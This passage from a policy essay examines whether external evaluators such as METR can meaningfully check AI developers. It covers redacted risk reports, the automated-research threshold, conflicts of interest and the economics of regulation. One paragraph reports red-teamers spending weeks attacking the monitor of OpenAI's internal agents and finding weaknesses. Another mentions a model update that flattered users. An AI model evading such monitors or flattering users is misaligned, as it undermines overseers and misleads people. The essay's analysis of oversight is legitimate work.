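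Readers have to take a lot on trust. METR's public estimate relies on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR had further reasons for settling on about two, but it can't publish them.

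The third review compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

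Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of progress, so the important number was two. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. Early in November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Publicity may have sped up the change, or Anthropic may have updated its forecast. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and the August report lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes to Anthropic's policy.

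Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't refuse access to its supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client. During the November assessment, one METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

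METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the models. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill. But money may not be the main problem, because in the experiments with hired agents, answering to a client biased judgments even when the pay was a flat fee. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. So far it has still been willing to embarrass Anthropic. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support a conclusion METR itself agreed with.

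Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Outsiders don't know why. An inspector with legal authority could have insisted on the check. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states may have that power, because Meta agreed to the audit in a court-approved deal.

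OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An earlier exercise suggests that outside assessors can help companies find flaws in their safeguards. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

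### Reasons to expect less defence

Any one AI model may be easier to replace than Meta's feed. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The Rundown AI reported in December that Amazon's new Ergo model passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A customer who can switch has little reason to lobby for a supplier. Rivals may even support restrictions on a developer, since they would gain its customers.

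If customers can easily switch to another model, a developer that faces a restriction alone would have fewer allies but more to lose. Switching would not help customers avoid a rule that covers every model, as most proposed AI laws would.

Buyers want products that work safely, but they mostly want safety for themselves. When users complained about an update that made its model flatter them, OpenAI withdrew it in three days. A bank won't pay for an agent that leaks its clients' records, but it has no direct interest in whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid.

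Developers' liability may grow as their systems become more autonomous. When a chatbot gives bad advice, its maker can argue that the user chose to act on it. When an agent empties a bank account by itself, no human decision comes between the software's action and the loss, so the victim should find it easier to prove the cause. In Becker's terms, the chance of punishment rises. Developers can respond by improving their agents or by writing contracts that pass the liability to the businesses that use the agents.

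Some AI developers ask for regulation. Amodei called on the industry in September to slow down, and Anthropic later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also drafted an AI bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the bill stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A developer can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that suits it. Even so, feeds and ad auctions have no close parallel to a chief executive publicly asking his own industry to slow down.

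AI can help regulators too. In the ad technology case, a model that can read millions of lines of code might have helped the government's expert catch up with Google's engineers, if the court had let him use one. Tran and colleagues have already used a model to sort through public comments on federal proposals. But most regulators would have to buy such a model from a company they regulate. They could use one developer's model to check another's, but only as long as several developers make good models.

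### Observations that would favour each side

| | If defence is growing | If it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator restricts one model | Large customers lobby for its owner | Customers switch within weeks |
| An evaluator publishes a critical report | It loses access or gets a narrower scope | It keeps its access, and the developer changes a product |
| A developer supports a new law | The law demands what the developer already does | The law would cost the developer income |
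| A developer presents safety evidence | Its own models wrote and checked most of it | Outsiders repeated the main tests |
| Governments adopt AI | They oppose rules that would interrupt the service | They write safety conditions into contracts and enforce them |

Some of these observations will be harder to interpret than others. A customer that lobbies against a rule may honestly think the rule is bad, and a developer may narrow an evaluator's scope to protect a real secret. The clearest sign would be a developer accepting an expensive restriction that its rivals don't face, since neither public relations nor competition would explain it well.

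METR's next assessment of Anthropic should be an early test. If the company restores the check on computing power and lets METR publish more of its evidence, the critical reports of October and November will have done METR no harm. If METR's access shrinks, Gyges's account of who controls that access will have been correct.
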